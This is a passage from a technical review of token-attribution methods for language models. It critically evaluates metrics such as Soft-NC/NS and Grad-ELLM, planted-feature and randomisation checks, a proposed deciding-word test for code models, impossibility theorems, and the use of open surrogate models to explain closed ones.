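Zhao and Shan, who developed ReAGent, also proposed Soft-NC and Soft-NS, softer versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Soft-NS keeps each token's embedding with a probability equal to its attribution score and otherwise sets it to zero. Soft-NC does the reverse, so the embeddings of high-scoring tokens are more likely to be set to zero. Both metrics measure how far the output distribution moves, relative to its movement when every embedding is zero, and higher scores are better for both.

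Huang and Chan found that methods do better on the metrics when they give high scores in general. On movie reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, random scores kept 80 words on average, while integrated gradients kept 18. Random scores got a Soft-NS of 0.132, compared with 0.089 for integrated gradients. The same flaw may have affected HETA's large lead on Soft-NC.

Their correction, π-Soft-NC and π-Soft-NS, raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average is a fixed value $\pi$:

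$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Scores of 0.64 and 0.04, for instance, average 0.34. With $\alpha = 1/2$ they become 0.8 and 0.2, which average 0.5 and keep their order. The researchers repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

They also introduce a new method, Grad-ELLM. For a head's output at the predicting position, it multiplies each value vector $v_i$ by a token weight $\lambda_i$ and by the gradient $w$ of the predicted token's logit with respect to the attention output:

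$$H_i = \max\Big(0, \sum_c w_c\, \lambda_i\, v_{i,c}\Big)$$

The weight $\lambda_i$ comes from the match between query and key, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. This spreads the scores more evenly than softmax would. Grad-ELLM adds these scores over several layers. It sets negative contributions to zero, so it can't show that `last` contributes negatively to `files`.

The table gives the average results for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on five English datasets. Higher is better in both columns.

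| Method | π-Soft-NC | π-Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.420 | 0.593 |
| Attention weights | 0.416 | 0.619 |
| Plain gradient | 0.385 | 0.603 |
| Random scores | 0.377 | 0.510 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.366 | 0.601 |

Grad-ELLM ranks first on π-Soft-NC but behind three of these methods on π-Soft-NS. Random scores beat integrated gradients on π-Soft-NC but come last on π-Soft-NS. On the two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, Grad-ELLM similarly ranks first of nine on π-Soft-NC but seventh on π-Soft-NS. On insertion curves, only random scores and ReAGent do worse than Grad-ELLM.

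Grad-ELLM's lead on π-Soft-NC is also fragile. It is only 0.003 with one of the smaller models and 0.032 with the other, but the larger lead comes almost entirely from BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM would fall to fourth place. The researchers also chose the number of layers that did best on these same metrics for each dataset and model, while most rival methods ran with default settings. Integrated gradients used 16 steps, fewer than Sundararajan and colleagues recommend.

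The two sentiment datasets are reasonably large, with 2,000 texts each, but the tables give no error margins, and a difference of 0.003 is too small to justify choosing a method. Most methods beat random scores only when $\pi$ was above 0.5, which is a more useful finding. None of the datasets contained code. Both metrics also measure changes across the whole vocabulary, so a study of names should use the change in the logit difference instead.

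### Six models and seven prompts

In May 2026, *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* compared its score with five other methods, including input times gradient, occlusion and ReAGent. It used comprehensiveness, sufficiency, deletion curves and infidelity to evaluate them on six models with 137 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The paper concludes that its score did better than the others or came close in most cases, but it presents the results in charts without giving the values.

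Seven prompts are too few to support a ranking. If two methods were equally good and every prompt had a winner, one would still win at least five of the seven about 45 percent of the time. Running six models on the same prompts helps less than adding new prompts, because an unusual prompt may affect all the models the same way. The prompts were short English passages and questions, such as when NASA launched the Cassini probe.

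The comparison is also biased towards the new score. The score averages over possible replacements for a token, and the deletion test also replaces tokens, so the test measures something close to what the score already computes. The paper suggests using the score as a baseline for tuning other methods, which would carry this bias over to them.

### Planting a feature

A test can avoid the circularity if the researcher knows in advance what the model uses. Zhou and colleagues ensured this by changing the training data. In their main text experiment, they gave each of 12,000 beer reviews a random label, so the original text could not predict it. They then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in reviews labeled negative. A model that predicts the new labels well must be using the articles.

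The trained model, an older recurrent design with an attention layer, was right more than 97 percent of the time. The articles were the only words that mattered, but they received 8.6 percent of the attention, barely more than their 7.9 percent share of the words. An attention map would therefore have barely distinguished them from the other words.

In a second experiment, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label. The articles in the other half were decoys that carried no information. When the informative articles were in the first half, they received an average of 15.9 percent of the attention over 11 training runs. The standard deviation was 25.7 points, so a single run could have made attention look either excellent or useless.

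These results are mainly of historical interest, because the models were small classifiers, not transformers that generate code. The decoys are still worth copying. FeatureSHAP's injected sentences tested only whether a method ignores irrelevant text, whereas Zhou and colleagues also tested whether it finds the relevant text.

### Randomising the weights

Zhou and colleagues credit Adebayo and colleagues with a different check from 2018, in which the analyst randomises a model's weights or its training labels and measures how the attribution changes. Randomising the weights is easier for a code model. The analyst computes an attribution table for the trained model, replaces the weights with random numbers, and recomputes the table for the same prompt and target.

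If the two tables rank the tokens in nearly the same order, the ranking comes mostly from the text or the architecture. A method that always favours rare names or recent tokens would fail this check. Passing the check shows only that the scores depend on what the model learned. Reversing the sign of every score would make a correct table wrong without changing the result.

### A test with one deciding word

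When the model is predicting a name, the analyst can put the answer in the prompt instead of the training data. In the following prompt, the next token should be `height`.

```python
def pick(mode, width, height):
    """Return the third argument.

    Added in the second release.
    """
    return
```

Changing "third" to "second" changes the correct name to `width`. The word before "release" is a decoy, so changing it should make no difference. The deciding word also doesn't resemble the correct name, so a method can't pass by highlighting copies of the predicted name.

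1. Choose several hundred pairs of argument names, each a single token with its leading space.
2. Write 16 versions of the prompt for each pair. Vary the order of the two names, the deciding word ("second" or "third"), the decoy word (the same two options) and which of the two sentences comes first.
3. Run the model on all the versions. Keep a pair only if the model prefers the right name every time and changing the decoy moves the logit difference by less than a tenth as much as changing the deciding word. Report how many pairs fail.
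4. Score the input tokens in every version that remains. Use the right name's logit minus the wrong name's as the target.
5. Count how often the deciding word scores higher than the decoy. Chance is 50 percent.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with random scores and with randomised weights. Both should come out near 50 percent.

Step 3 is essential because the model may not follow the rule that determines the right answer. Comparing the deciding word with the decoy is fairer than requiring the deciding word to rank first, since `width` and `height` in the definition may rightly get large scores when the model copies a name from there.

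The 16 versions of one pair are not independent, so the sample size is the number of pairs. With 400 pairs, the margin of error is at most about 5 percentage points. A method that scores the deciding word by swapping "third" and "second" would pass almost automatically, because step 3 selects prompts with that same swap. So the test is most useful for methods that don't use the swap, such as gradients and attention weights. Passing the test doesn't guarantee accurate scores in long files or for names made of several subtokens.

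### What no complete and linear method can guarantee

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a limit on attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores sum to the change in the model's output from its baseline value. It is linear if, when the model adds up a separate function of each input, each input's score depends only on that input's function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

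The proof assumes that the input can vary continuously around its current value, as an embedding can, and that the baseline lies outside the region of interest. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes many piecewise linear functions, as neural networks of reasonable size do. Under these assumptions, someone who sees only the scores can't generally do better than random guessing about how the model responds to changes in an input near its current value.

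If a function $f$ has only one input, with value 2 and baseline 0, completeness requires that input's score to be $f(2) - f(0)$.

| Function | Score | Effect of a slight increase from 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 2 | Output rises |
| $\min(2x, 2)$ | 2 | No change |
| $3x$ up to $x = 1$, then $4 - x$ | 2 | Output falls |
| $2x$ up to $x = 1$, then $4 - 2x$ | 0 | Output falls |

The first three functions have the same score but respond differently to the change. The fourth has a score of zero, although its output is sensitive to the input. A positive score therefore doesn't imply that increasing the input raises the output, and a zero score doesn't imply that the input has no effect.

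The theorem concerns the worst case over all models in the class. It means that completeness and linearity alone can't show that a given table for a given code model is reliable, but it doesn't prove that the table is misleading. Bilodeau and colleagues also report failures in experiments on eight datasets of images and tabular data.

For a linear model, the scores show how the output responds to a change in the input. For a very small change, the plain gradient shows this. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and running the model many times on altered inputs. For example, replacing `size` in the docstring with several other names directly tests whether it matters there.

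### When the model is closed

Many widely used models are available only through interfaces that don't expose gradients or activations. An analyst may instead compute an attribution table on an open model and hope that it also explains the closed one. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Surrogate Fidelity* on eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families.

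For yes/no questions about a passage, they recorded the log-probability of "true" minus that of "false". This equals the difference between the two logits, so it can be computed whenever the interface returns both log-probabilities. They then removed one sentence at a time from the passage and recorded how much this difference changed. For each pair of models, they measured agreement by $r^2$, the share of the variation in one model's changes that is explained by a straight-line fit to the other's.

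| Compared between models | Median $r^2$ |
|---|---|
| Predictions | 0.72 |
| Effects of removing sentences | 0.45 |
| Effects of removing single words | 0.17 |
| Average attention weights (open models only) | 0.90 |

Random variation between runs can't explain the 0.45, because even the noisiest pair could have reached about 0.91. Attention weights were very similar across models but explained only 0.2 percent of the variation in the effects of removing sentences. Two models with similar attention maps may therefore depend on different parts of the text.

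Much of the agreement on predictions came from both models separating true answers from false ones, which makes the gap between predictions and effects less striking. Among questions whose answer was "true", the medians were 0.50 for predictions and 0.43 for effects. Among questions whose answer was "false", they were 0.41 and 0.43.

Qwen 2.5-14B, an open model, was better at identifying the passage sentence that most influenced GPT-4o when one sentence strongly supported Qwen's own answer. On the one-third of prompts where this support was strongest, Qwen identified the correct sentence 82 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for a simple rule based on shared words and 29 percent for chance. On the other prompts, it was right only 47 percent of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help predict when it would identify the correct sentence.

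The study covers classification, not code, and agreement was lowest for single words and smaller units, which are the units that need scores when explaining a name. Chlenski and colleagues recommend measuring agreement for the task at hand. For identifiers, the analyst can replace the same names in both models' prompts and compare how much the log-probability of `files` minus that of `last` changes in each model. If the changes disagree, the open model's gradients are poor evidence about the closed model. If the two tokenizers split a name differently, the comparison should use the probability of the whole name.

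If an interface returns log-probabilities, the analyst can also run replacement tests on the closed model itself, without a surrogate. The hosted models in the study returned only the 19 most likely tokens, so an unlikely foil may be missing. The study left out the Claude and GPT-5 families because they return no log-probabilities. For such models, the analyst can sample many completions and count the names. If 73 of 100 samples give `files` and 27 give `last`, the estimated logit difference is $\log(73/27) \approx 1.0$, with a standard error of about 0.23. This assumes that the interface samples from the model's unmodified probabilities. The estimate is precise enough to detect the fall of 2 after replacing `size` in the running example, but not the effect of a comma that contributes 0.05.
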